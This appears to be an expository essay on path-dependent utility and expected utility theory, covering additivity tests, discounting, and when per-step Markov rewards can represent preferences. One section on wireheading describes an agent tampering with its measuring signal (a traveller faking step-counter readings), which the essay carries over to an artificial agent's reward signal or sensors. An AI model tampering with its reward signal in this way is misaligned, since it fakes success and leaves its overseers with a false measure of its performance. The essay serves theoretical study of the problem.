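# Path-dependent utility and the wireheading problem

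## Momentary utility, the value of a whole history, and wireheading

A path-dependent utility assigns a value to a whole course of events. That value can depend on the order of the events and how they combine, as well as on how things end and how good each moment was. Wireheading is a failure in which an agent tampers with the signal meant to measure its success, or with whatever produces that signal, and so gets the signal without succeeding. People often discuss the two together because an agent that collects a score at every moment has a motive to tamper with the score, and valuing whole courses of events looks like a possible remedy. Whether it is one depends on some distinctions from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. The example of a short holiday introduces these distinctions.

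### A three-day trip

A traveller spends three days in a seaside town. Each day is sunny or rainy, and she either walks along the coast or goes to the museum. The *state* is the situation at a given step, here the day's weather, and the *action* is what she does in it. A *history*, also called a path or trajectory, is the full sequence of states and actions, such as sun and a walk, then rain and the museum, then sun and another walk. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far. "Walk when it is sunny, otherwise go to the museum" is a policy, and so is "walk every day until you get soaked", which requires some memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defines a policy in this general way, as a function from the entire past trajectory to probabilities over actions.

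*Momentary utility* is a number for how good one time step is by itself. Suppose a walk in the sun is worth 8, a walk in the rain 2, and the museum 5 in any weather. *Path utility* is a number for how good a whole history is. The simplest path utility adds up the momentary utilities of each day, which gives 8 + 5 + 8 = 21 for the trip just described. A path utility is *additive* when it equals a sum of momentary utilities, possibly discounted so that later steps count for less.

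Now suppose the traveller also likes variety, so that a trip with both a walk and a museum visit is worth 6 more than the sum of its days. In three days of sun, walking every day is worth 24, and swapping the first walk for the museum raises the total to 27. But if she is already going to the museum on the second day, the same swap lowers the total from 27 to 24. If the total were a sum of daily values, the swap would change it by the same amount both times, so no set of daily numbers can reproduce her valuation, even if the numbers differ from one day to the next. Such a path utility is called *holistic*, meaning that no sum of momentary utilities can reproduce it, given a fixed description of the states. The description has to be fixed because a sum becomes possible again if each day's description includes whether she has already been to the museum.

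*Reward* is the number that a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, receives at each step and that its designers build or train it to accumulate. It differs from both kinds of utility. If the traveller wears a step counter and tries to raise its evening reading, that reading serves as the reward, but it need not match how good the day was. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that any path utility can be turned into rewards by making each step's reward the change in path utility it brings. However, such a reward generally depends on everything that came before, and a bounded agent may be unable to compute it. A *Markov reward*, by contrast, depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state).

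### Preferences over gambles

Choices between guaranteed outcomes show only how a person ranks them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk could assign them utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, describes how Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" concluded that utility had no numerical meaning beyond this order. In 1926 Frank Ramsey pointed out that choices under uncertainty show more than a ranking. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

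The method assigns a utility of 0 to the traveller's worst trip and 1 to her best. She finds any trip in between exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst trips, and the trip's utility is the chance of the best trip in that gamble. If the chance is 60 per cent, the utility is 0.6. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but her preferences then determine all the other utilities.

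This works only if her preferences over gambles meet four conditions, which decision theorists call axioms.

- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is itself a judgment. Bowling and colleagues contrast liking an apple and a banana equally with having no ranking at all, as may happen with virtues such as justice and mercy.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
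- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Independence is the least obvious of the four. Take someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and offer her two equally weighted coins. One pays an apple on heads, the other a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. By independence she must prefer the apple coin. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has already landed and nobody has looked. If it came up tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it came up heads, the apple is better. (The textbook lists a fifth axiom, that only the final probabilities matter and not the number of stages in a gamble. Other versions build this into the notation.)

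Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet these axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent ranks gambles by *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for the choice of its zero and unit. The theorem is about the pattern of an agent's preferences, so it doesn't require the agent to calculate or feel anything.

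"Utility" once meant pleasure. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate *decision utility*, the weight of an outcome in someone's choices, from *experienced utility*, the pleasure or pain it brings. In their example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Their decision utility is equal for him, but their experienced utility is very different. The paper proposes measuring experienced utility at each instant and, under certain assumptions, adding up these measurements over time to get a total. Momentary utility can mean pleasure in this sense, but it can also measure how much a day's walking or learning is worth.

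### What counts as an outcome

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the theorem for gambles over a set of outcomes and puts no condition on what those outcomes are like. In practice, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the outcomes must specify everything that matters to the agent. For example, if you care about your partner's prison sentence as well as your own, each outcome must list both.

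In *Aggregating utility across time*, Schwarz treats the outcome of a game of chess, for example, as the entire sequence of stages. He does not assume that its utility can be split into a utility for each stage. He finds two alternatives unsatisfactory. Counting only the final result makes every win equally good, even though a player may also enjoy a novel position at move 23. Adding up a separate utility for each stage has strange consequences when a decision affects how many stages there are.

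His objection to adding is that the ranking of histories can depend on where zero is set. Eleven stages worth 1 each total 11, which beats a single stage worth 10. Subtracting 2 from every stage should be a harmless change of scale, but it reverses the ranking, because the long history is then worth −11 and the short one 8. The problem doesn't arise between histories of equal length, because the shift changes every total by the same amount. Nor does it arise for a path utility derived directly from gambles over whole histories, because a change of zero then adds the same constant to every history, whatever its length.

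Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that the theorem applies to whole trajectories without further assumptions. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise states that preferences over gambles on finitely many trajectories fit a function from trajectories to numbers if and only if they satisfy the axioms. Such a function can be large. Each day of the seaside trip has four possibilities (two kinds of weather, two activities), so the three days have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. A path utility may need a separate number for each history, while a sum that treats every day alike needs only four numbers.

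### Adding and averaging

An agent that adds up momentary utilities under uncertainty might seem to follow a different rule from one that takes the expectation of a path utility. In fact it follows the same rule in a special case. Write *p*(*h*) for the probability of a history *h* under some policy, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ for the utilities of its three days. If path utility is the sum of the days, its expected value is

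Σ *p*(*h*) × [*u*₁(*h*) + *u*₂(*h*) + *u*₃(*h*)],

where Σ runs over all histories. Multiplying out the bracket and grouping the terms by day gives

Σ *p*(*h*)*u*₁(*h*) + Σ *p*(*h*)*u*₂(*h*) + Σ *p*(*h*)*u*₃(*h*),

which is the expected utility of day one plus that of day two plus that of day three. Mathematicians call this property the linearity of expectation. (Discounting only multiplies each term by a constant. Histories without end need more care, because the sum may not settle on any value.)

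Suppose each day is independently sunny or rainy with equal probability, and the traveller walks when it is sunny and goes to the museum when it rains. Each day then has an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5, so three days have an expected utility of 19.5. Averaging over whole trips gives the same answer. Of the eight equally likely weather sequences, one is worth 24, three are worth 21, three are worth 18 and one is worth 15, for an average of 19.5. The result also holds when the days are not independent. If the traveller is equally likely to get three days of sun or three of rain, the trip is worth either 24 or 15, and the average is still 19.5.

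So whoever maximizes the sum of expected momentary utilities is maximizing the expectation of an additive path utility. But someone who maximizes expected path utility need not be maximizing a sum of expected momentary utilities. Consider the traveller who likes variety. When the days are independent, six of the eight weather sequences contain both sun and rain, so she gets the bonus of 6 three times out of four and her expected path utility is 24. When all three days have the same weather, the same policy never gets her the bonus and her expected path utility drops to 19.5, although the chance of sun on any given day has not changed. To evaluate a plan, she needs the probabilities of whole histories, whereas a traveller who adds up daily utilities needs only the probabilities for each day.

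She can also do better by remembering what she did on earlier days. With independent weather, if she switches activities on the third day whenever she spent the first two the same way, regardless of the weather, her expected path utility rises to 24.75, the highest of any policy. On a sunny third day, for example, she goes to the museum after two walks but goes walking if she has done one of each. She is still maximizing expected utility in the full sense of the theorem, so path dependence is consistent with it.

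### Wireheading and the hedonic shortcut

A traveller who wants exercise and uses the step counter as her guide could sit on her hotel bed and shake it until it shows ten thousand steps. This is *wireheading*, because the counter is meant to measure walking and she has produced a false reading by interfering with how it works. She may do this knowing that the reading is false. If she wants a high reading, shaking the counter is an easier way to get it than walking. In formal models, an artificial agent's reward signal or sensors take the place of the counter.

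A *hedonic shortcut* is a way of getting real pleasure without the activities that normally bring it. Someone who drinks wine alone in the hotel to get the warm feeling of an evening with friends has taken one. Because the pleasure is real, no measurement has to be false. The word "wireheading" suggests a wire run into the brain's pleasure centres, which is closer to the wine example than to the counter example. That may be why people use the word for both.

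The two do have something in common. Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure as a "go" signal that guides an organism to continue important activities, such as eating energy-rich food. The wine sets off such a signal without the activity. But they note that natural selection favours fitness and does not necessarily produce creatures that maximize pleasure. The drinker has lost nothing if what she values is pleasure, but if she values the company of her friends, she has missed it, however good she feels.

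### Four questions

People tend to conflate four questions when they argue about path-dependent utility and wireheading. One is whether value adds up over time. The traveller's taste for variety is a reason to doubt that it always does, but this taste concerns only the form of her path utility.

What the value is about is a separate question. It might be about walks actually taken, readings on a counter, or pleasure. The difference can be easy to miss in the formal literature, because Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build their trajectories from states of the world, while Bowling and colleagues build their histories from actions and *percepts*, the information an agent receives through its inputs. A traveller could have a holistic path utility over percepts, such as a wish to see the reading rise every day, and satisfy it by shaking the counter a little longer each evening. Another traveller,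 whose utility is just the sum of the miles she has actually walked, would gain nothing by shaking it.

The value of a history also depends on which moment's values we use to judge it. Suppose the traveller sets out loving coastal walks and knows that by the third day she will care only for the hotel bar. She can judge the third day by the tastes she has now or by those she will have then. *Current-function evaluation* means judging every future step by the utility function the agent has now. Schwarz favours this approach for rational choice, holding that the preferences that count at the first choice are the ones the agent has at that time. Scoring each day by that day's tastes would instead give her a reason to acquire tastes that are easy to satisfy.

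The remaining question is whether taking an expectation is the right way to handle risk. Three museum days are worth 15 for certain. Three days of walking under a single weather system are worth 24 or 6 with equal chances, which also averages 15, but a cautious traveller may well prefer the museum. The four axioms allow this preference. Her path utility can place the museum trip more than halfway from the wet trip to the sunny one, so expected utility still describes her choices, although the expected sum of the original daily numbers does not. A deeper objection to expected utility would require preferences over gambles that no assignment of numbers to histories can fit, and anyone who defends such preferences must reject at least one of the axioms.

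## When the value of a history is the sum of its moments

The variety-loving traveller's choices between guaranteed trips show that no sum of daily values can represent her preferences. Other agents rank every guaranteed history as a sum would, but their choices between gambles don't fit the sum. To test whether an agent who ranks guaranteed histories this way has an additive path utility, we have to offer her gambles that give each day's outcomes the same probabilities but combine them differently across days.

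### Two gambles over two days

Suppose each of two days is either good, written 1, or bad, written 0. Gamble A gives two good days if a fair coin lands heads and two bad days if it lands tails. Gamble B gives exactly one good day, the first on heads and the second on tails. Under both gambles, each day has an even chance of being good.

An agent with an additive path utility must be indifferent between A and B. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for her utilities for the two days, which may be different functions. The expected utilities are

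A: ½[*u*₁(1) + *u*₂(1)] + ½[*u*₁(0) + *u*₂(0)]

B: ½[*u*₁(1) + *u*₂(0)] + ½[*u*₁(0) + *u*₂(1)]

Both lines contain the same four terms, each multiplied by one half, so they are equal whatever the four numbers are. Discounting the second day or giving a bad day an extremely low value doesn't change this.

Suppose an agent's path utility *U* is 1 for two good days, 0.7 for one good day, on either day, and 0 for two bad days. Gamble A is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 to her, and gamble B is worth 0.7. She prefers B, even though she ranks guaranteed histories just as counting good days would.

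For her to be indifferent, the two expected utilities would have to match. Doubling both sides of that equation gives the condition

*U*(1,1) + *U*(0,0) = *U*(1,0) + *U*(0,1).

In other words, *U*(1,1) − *U*(0,1) = *U*(1,0) − *U*(0,0), so turning the first day from bad to good must add the same amount whether the second day is good or bad. For this agent it adds 0.3 if the second day is good and 0.7 if it is bad. The condition is also sufficient, because when it holds, the daily utilities *u*₁(*x*) = *U*(*x*,0) and *u*₂(*y*) = *U*(0,*y*) − *U*(0,0) add up to *U*(*x*,*y*) for all four histories.

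The same agent's expected utility depends on the correlation between the two days. Let *q* be the chance of two good days and also the chance of two bad days, so that each day still has an even chance of being good. Her expected utility is then *q* × 1 + (1 − 2*q*) × 0.7 = 0.7 − 0.4*q*. This is 0.7 under gamble B, 0.6 if the days are independent and 0.5 under gamble A.

People can have ordinary reasons for either preference. Someone who dreads a holiday ruined from start to finish will choose B. Someone who needs two clear days to cross a mountain pass will choose A, because one clear day is useless to them. A wish to learn the outcome early or late cannot explain the choice, because under both gambles the first day reveals what the second will be.

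Preferring B does not violate the independence axiom of expected utility either. That axiom is about the branches of a gamble, only one of which happens, whereas both days of a history happen. Chocolate that you would have got on tails does not change the taste of the apple you got on heads, but a good Monday may well change how much a good Tuesday matters. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* distinguishes independence for risk from "conjoint independence", which is about attributes that an agent gets together. Jacob Marschak, John Nash, Herman Rubin and Norman Dalkey recognized the importance of independence for risk in the late 1940s, while conjoint independence comes from consumer theory and the study of decisions with several criteria.

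### From two days to any number

In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) extended the test to histories of any fixed length. He considered an agent who ranks gambles over histories by expected utility, in a world where any kind of day can follow any other. Her path utility is additive exactly when she is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities for what happens on each day, taken separately.

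Half of this follows from the linearity of expectation, since a sum of daily expected utilities uses only the odds for each day. For the other half, take three days and choose some kind of day as a reference, written 0. An even gamble between (*x*,*y*,*z*) and (0,0,0) gives each day the same odds as an even gamble between (*x*,0,0) and (0,*y*,*z*). Indifference therefore requires

*U*(*x*,*y*,*z*) + *U*(0,0,0) = *U*(*x*,0,0) + *U*(0,*y*,*z*).

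The same step separates the second day from the third:

*U*(0,*y*,*z*) + *U*(0,0,0) = *U*(0,*y*,0) + *U*(0,0,*z*).

Adding the two equations and cancelling *U*(0,*y*,*z*) leaves

*U*(*x*,*y*,*z*) = *U*(*x*,0,0) + *U*(0,*y*,0) + *U*(0,0,*z*) − 2*U*(0,0,0).

Each of the first three terms on the right depends on a single day and the last is a constant, so *U* is a sum of daily utilities. The argument uses only coin tosses between two histories, so an agent who passes the test for coin tosses passes it for all gambles. The daily utilities are unique except that we may choose one unit for all of them and a separate zero for each.

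Fishburn first published the result in 1965, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. There he was concerned with how people rate job candidates or products by adding up scores, often without noticing that this assumes independence. The result requires only that the utility function be of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind. The function need not be continuous, for example, and the things it covers need not be quantities.

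Fishburn doubted that people meet the condition when the things being added are alike. In his example, one gamble gives either a low income in both of two years or a high income in both, and another gives one low year and one high year, in either order. He suspected that many people would prefer the second. He thought the condition more reasonable for unlike attributes, such as the cost of a bridge and the time it takes to build. The days of a single life are like one another, so by his standard adding their values is harder to justify.

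The assumption that any day can follow any other matters too. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, an agent moving through a world of states cannot combine steps freely, because each step has to start where the last one ended. Fifty-fifty gambles may then fail to reveal that a utility is not additive. Suppose a traveller spends the first day in one of three towns and the second on one of three islands. Boats from Town 1 go to islands X and Z, boats from Town 2 to X and Y, and boats from Town 3 to Y and Z, so she can make six of the nine possible pairings. No two different coin tosses between these trips have matching odds for both days, so a test that uses only coin tosses has nothing to compare. But a lottery with equal chances of 1X, 2Y and 3Z matches one with equal chances of 2X, 3Y and 1Z on both days. If she prefers one of these lotteries to the other, her utility is not additive.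 Fishburn's general condition covers such cases because it requires indifference between all gambles with matching daily odds, not just fifty-fifty ones. He proved his result for two time steps, and for finite sets of histories of any length. He notes in his summary that he found the proof for longer histories from infinite sets too late to include it.

Some path utilities are partly additive, in that they are sums of terms for each pair of neighbouring days. Suppose someone dislikes doing the same thing two days running but doesn't otherwise care how the days fit together. Over three days *x*, *y*, *z*, her utility has the form *v*(*x*,*y*) + *w*(*y*,*z*). Fishburn shows that a path utility has this form exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same odds for what happens on each pair of neighbouring days.

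The traveller who likes variety fails even this weaker test. Say she has three days of sun and a choice of two gambles. The first gives even odds of walking every day or of the sequence museum, walk, museum. The second gives even odds of walk, walk, museum or of museum, walk, walk. Both gambles give the same odds for days one and two together, and for days two and three together. But if a walk is worth 8, a museum visit is worth 5 and doing both adds a bonus of 6, the first gamble is worth 24 and the second 27. Her bonus depends on the whole trip, so she would have to remember the first day until the third.

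### Aversion to good and bad days that come together

An agent can be very cautious about each day and still be indifferent between gambles A and B. Suppose each day brings a sum of money, and its utility is the square root of that sum. An even chance of £400 or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × 20 = 10, the same as a certain £100, so she would give up as much as half the expected money to avoid the risk. But if she adds these utilities across days, she does not care whether her lucky days come together.

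People who prefer B are therefore cautious in a different way. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a type of risk aversion that only utility functions with more than one attribute can have. Suppose each of two attributes has a better and a worse level. An agent with this aversion prefers a 50–50 gamble between the two mixed outcomes to a 50–50 gamble between the better level of both and the worse level of both. If the attributes are days, she prefers B to A. Richard examined three forms of utility function that combine separate utilities for each attribute, and found that only the form he called "negative multiplicative" shows this aversion. The additive form does not. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* later extended his results from fairly regular utility functions to almost arbitrary ones.

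In a negative multiplicative utility, the agent starts from a constant and subtracts a product. The agent who values one good day at 0.7 has a utility of this form. Let *m* be 1 for a bad day and 3/7 for a good one. Then

*U* = 1.225 × (1 − *m*₁ × *m*₂)

gives 0 for two bad days, 0.7 for one good day and 1 for two. She behaves as if there were a ceiling at 1.225 and every good day closed four sevenths of the remaining gap. The first good day closes 0.7 of it and the second closes 0.3.

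This agent's past doesn't change her ranking of what may happen next. After a good first day she still prefers a good second day to a bad one, and if there were more days ahead she would rank gambles over them as she always had. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call such preferences memoryless, and they show what memorylessness adds to the four axioms of expected utility. The value of a history can then be built up from two numbers for each step, an amount *r* that the step contributes and a positive factor *m* by which it multiplies the value of everything after it:

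value of the history = *r* + *m* × (value of the rest).

For the agent in the example, a good day has *r* = 0.7 and *m* = 3/7, and a bad day has *r* = 0 and *m* = 1. Two good days are therefore worth 0.7 + 3/7 × 0.7 = 1.

To get a plain sum, *m* must be 1 for every step. This requires a stronger axiom, that replacing the past does not change a comparison between futures even when the history is only one branch of a larger gamble. The proof uses two gambles similar to A and B. The first gives an even chance of a step followed by some further history, or of nothing. The second gives an even chance of the step alone, or of the further history alone. If the further history has value *v*, the first gamble is worth (*r* + *mv*)/2 and the second is worth (*r* + *v*)/2. An agent who is indifferent between them must have *m* = 1, unless *v* is zero.

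A multiplicative utility also restricts how good or bad a day can be. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, derived the additive form, the multiplicative form and a third, "quasi-additive" one. They showed that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either the additive form holds or some preferences reverse. The multiplicative case shows why. For two days it can be written

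*U* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *k* × *v*₁ × *v*₂ = *v*₁ + (1 + *k* × *v*₁) × *v*₂,

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the utilities of the separate days and *k* is a constant. If *k* is negative and the first day can be good without limit, the bracket eventually drops below zero, and from then on a better second day makes the history worse. If *k* is positive, a sufficiently terrible first day has the same effect. In the example *k* is −40/49, and the bracket reaches zero just when *v*₁ reaches the ceiling of 1.225. So an agent of this kind can avoid reversals only if there is a limit to how good one of her days can be.

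### Rankings that add when gambles do not

Economists often say that preferences are additive over time when they mean only that a sum reproduces the agent's ranking of guaranteed histories. This ordinal kind of additivity is weaker than Fishburn's condition. The standard result comes from Gérard Debreu's 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, republished online in 2013. It relies on a notion of separability. A set of days is separable if the agent's ranking of what might happen on those days, with everything else held fixed, does not depend on what the rest is fixed at. If at least three days matter to the agent, her ranking is continuous and every set of days is separable, then some sum of daily utilities reproduces the ranking. (Continuity here means roughly that tiny changes to a history do not produce jumps in the ranking.)

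If a history has only two days, separability does not guarantee that its value is the sum of daily utilities. Suppose the agent is indifferent between (*x*,*r*) and (*z*,*q*), and also between (*z*,*p*) and (*y*,*r*). If daily utilities add, then adding the two equations and cancelling *z* and *r* shows that (*x*,*p*) and (*y*,*q*) must be equally good. Separability alone does not guarantee this, so it has to be an extra condition.

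We can picture the condition by plotting the first day along one axis and the second along the other, then drawing an indifference curve through each set of equally good histories. If a sum fits the ranking, we can stretch the two axes until these curves become parallel straight lines. Debreu's proof relies on a theorem by Gerhard Thomsen about when three families of curves can be straightened in this way. Here the three families are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the indifference curves.

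Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied infinite histories of consumption. He showed that for broad classes of these histories, impatience, the preference for having satisfactions sooner, follows from conditions that don't assume it. The most important is *stationarity*. If two histories have the same first period, removing it and shifting the rest one period earlier must leave their ranking unchanged. He also assumed that there is no complementarity between periods, that the ranking is continuous, that the first period matters, and that there is a best and a worst history.

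Stationarity leads to a constant discount factor in the following way. Once we know that some sum of daily utilities fits the ranking, we can compare the utilities that apply from the second day onwards with those that apply from the first. By stationarity both must produce the same ranking of futures. Since the daily utilities behind a given ranking are unique apart from the choice of unit and zeros, each day's utility function must be a rescaled copy of the previous day's. With ρ for the scale factor, the value of a history becomes

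*u*(*x*₁) + ρ*u*(*x*₂) + ρ²*u*(*x*₃) + …

The factor ρ must be less than 1, or events in the remote future would never stop mattering and the sum would not converge. A factor below 1 also implies impatience. For example, if ρ is 0.9 and a good day is worth 1 more than a bad one, a good day followed by a bad one is worth 0.1 more than the reverse.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, point out two technical faults in Koopmans's own treatment. He never specified which histories the agent was supposed to rank, and his axioms unintentionally forced utility to be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues repair this by ranking only histories whose discounted sum is finite. To avoid using the sum in its own derivation, they state this restriction as a condition on preferences that what happens far enough in the future has little effect on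 choices. They also show that, given stationarity, it is enough to assume separability for the first two periods. Stationarity is the theory's weak point as a description of people. The paper calls it the model's most critical empirical condition, and observed violations of it led economists to alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting.

Debreu's conditions for additivity over separate days and Koopmans's axioms concern guaranteed histories, so they don't determine how an agent chooses between gambles A and B. For example, suppose an investor starts with one unit of money, which quadruples in a good year and stays the same in a bad one. Her wealth after two years is 16, 4 or 1. This is a product of yearly multipliers, but its logarithm is a sum that ranks guaranteed histories in the same order. The table compares three path utilities that share this ranking of guaranteed histories.

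| Path utility | Two good years | One good year | Two bad years | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final wealth | 16 | 4 | 1 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Logarithm of wealth (base 2) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Minus 1 divided by wealth | −0.0625 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.53 | −0.25 |

An investor who maximizes expected wealth prefers A, one who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth is indifferent, and the third prefers B. Yet all three could agree on every choice between guaranteed histories. Taking logarithms preserves the order of those histories but changes the spacing between their values, which can change which gamble has the higher expected value. Only the logarithmic path utility in the table is additive in the sense that matters for expected utility.

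Discounted expected sums therefore also need assumptions about gambles. Fishburn uses three: the agent must be indifferent between two gambles if, for each period, both give the same odds; she must rank gambles about a single period the same way whichever period it is; and she must satisfy a version of stationarity for gambles. He calls these conditions "of course, doubtful in most situations".

### Length and the zero point

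So far the histories being compared have been equally long, except for the comparison with an empty history in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's proof. Schwarz objects to adding when choices affect how long the history lasts. Eleven stages worth 1 each beat a single stage worth 10, but lose to it if we subtract 2 from every stage. He also rejects the original ranking. If the stages are stages of a life, adding favours a very long and barely tolerable life over a short and happy one, and he thinks it is surely not irrational to prefer the short one.

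Averaging the stages avoids both problems, but Schwarz shows that it creates others. A barely tolerable life has a low average however long it lasts, and subtracting 2 from every stage lowers every average by 2, so the ranking stays the same. However, a long life in which every stage is worth −10 has a better average than a single stage worth −11, although it contains far more misery. Similarly, if a happy life has six stages worth 10 each, adding one miserable stage worth −5 at the end lowers the average to about 7.9, while adding three acceptable stages worth 3 each lowers it to about 7.7, so averaging ranks the life with the miserable stage higher. Schwarz allows that someone might have such preferences but denies that rationality requires them.

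A defender of sums can reply that the zero was never arbitrary. On this view, a stage is worth 0 if adding it to a history makes the history neither better nor worse. Subtracting 2 from every stage can turn stages worth having into stages worth avoiding, so it describes a different agent. Similarly, taking £2 off every item on a shopping bill favours the customer with more items, which a change of currency would not do. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem for additive preferences supports the reply. It covers histories of any finite length and gives the empty history utility 0. The values of the steps are unique except for multiplication by a positive number, so the theorem does not permit adding a constant to each step.

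Bleichrodt and colleagues, by contrast, allow adding a constant to the utility of every period. All their histories are endless, so adding *c* to each period raises every total by the same amount, *c*/(1 − ρ). We can get the same effect in Schwarz's example by extending the shorter history with ten stages of nothing, each worth 0. The totals are then 11 and 10. Subtracting 2 from every stage, including the empty ones, changes them to −11 and −12, so the longer history's total is still higher by 1. The defender still has to say how a stage of living compares with a stage of nothing, which is a substantive judgment about value.

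The reply deals with the shifting zero, but it does not make the long, barely tolerable life any less attractive to someone who adds up the value of each stage. The defender can say that the numbers 1 and 10 represent trade-offs, so a stage "worth 10" is by definition as good as ten stages worth 1. If barely tolerable stages are worth only 0.01 by this measure, 1,001 of them still beat the stage worth 10. Enough stages of any fixed positive value will exceed 10, so a person who prefers the short happy life however long the alternative lasts does not have an additive path utility.

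Schwarz finds a related problem that doesn't depend on where zero is set. Suppose what matters is the accuracy of a person's beliefs at each stage of her life, and we measure the inaccuracy of her confidence *x* that a fair coin landed heads by squaring its distance from the truth (1 for heads, 0 for tails). If the coin lands heads, she wakes up, lives for one stage and dies. If it lands tails, she lives for nine stages with the same confidence and never learns the result. Since heads and tails are equally likely, her expected total inaccuracy is lowest when (1 − *x*)² + 9*x*² is lowest, which is at *x* = 0.1. She should therefore wake up 90 per cent confident of tails, merely because tails would give her more stages in which to be right. Adding a constant to each stage would not change this, since her confidence doesn't affect how long she lives.

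Averaging leads to the opposite mistake. If she learns after the first of the nine stages that the coin landed tails, the expression to minimize is (1 − *x*)² + *x*²/9, and she should wake up 90 per cent confident of heads. For choices and for morality, Schwarz's answer is to value the whole sequence instead of treating the stages as separate. He doubts that we can do the same for accuracy.

Discounting limits how much length can add to a history's value. If each stage counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, an endless series of stages worth 1 each totals 10, so no finite number of them can match a single stage worth 10 at the start. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a chance of the history ending at each step, here 10 per cent, can imitate a discount factor. Later stages then count for less because they may never come. But in Schwarz's choice between two lives, both lengths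 are certain, so a discount there would have to express a preference for good stages to come early.

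## What a reward at each step can and cannot express

Reinforcement learning agents learn to behave so that the sum of their rewards, usually discounted, is as high as possible on average. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, proposed in 2004, is that having a goal or purpose of any kind amounts to the "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", a scalar being a single number. Bowling and colleagues point out that if this is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

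Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward can depend on. If a goal is just a rule that picks one action for each state, the hypothesis is trivially true because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, the reward can be +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. It is also trivially true of any path utility if the reward can depend on the whole history.

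It is hard for a Markov reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the full ranking matters because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. The reward must therefore also correctly order the flawed policies the algorithm might produce.

### An axiom about time

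Bowling and colleagues ask what preferences must satisfy, beyond the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, for a Markov reward to represent them. Write *t*·*A* for the gamble *A* with the step *t* put in front of it. Their fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, attaches to each step *t* a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. It requires that for all gambles *A* and *B*

1/(1 + γ(*t*)) (*t*·*A*) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) *B* ~ 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) (*t*·*B*) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) *A*.

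The fractions are probabilities, and ~ means that the agent is indifferent. Taking expected utilities on both sides, multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*) and rearranging gives a more readable form:

*U*(*t*·*A*) − *U*(*t*·*B*) = γ(*t*) × [*U*(*A*) − *U*(*B*)].

Putting *t* first multiplies the difference in value between two futures by γ(*t*). If γ(*t*) is 1, each gamble is a coin toss between two histories, one of which starts with the extra step *t*, and the agent doesn't care which history starts with it.

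If *B* is the empty history, with a value of 0, the equation becomes

*U*(*t*·*A*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *U*(*A*),

where *r*(*t*) is the value of the step alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward *r* and discount γ represent them in this way. The rewards are unique except for their unit. The preferences also settle what kind of sum the agent maximizes. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a γ of 1 throughout gives plain totals, and a γ that keeps dropping to 0 cuts the history into separate episodes.

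The agent who values one good day at 0.7 and two at 1 satisfies the axiom with γ = 3/7 for a good day. The axiom then requires her to be indifferent between one good day for certain and a 70 per cent chance of two good days, with nothing otherwise, and she values both at 0.7. So she has a Markov reward in this sense, although her path utility is not additive. The theorem allows this because the discount on her second day can depend on what happened on the first. "Cumulative sum" therefore covers more here than sums with a fixed discount rate.

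Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive almost the same recursive formula from memorylessness, but their multiplier can be any positive number. It exceeds 1 when a good day makes the next one more valuable. For example, if one clear day is worth 0.2 and two are worth 1, a clear day has a multiplier of 4. Bowling and colleagues exclude multipliers above 1. They prove that without this limit their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness, and that with γ fixed at 1 it is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom, which makes utility a plain sum of rewards.

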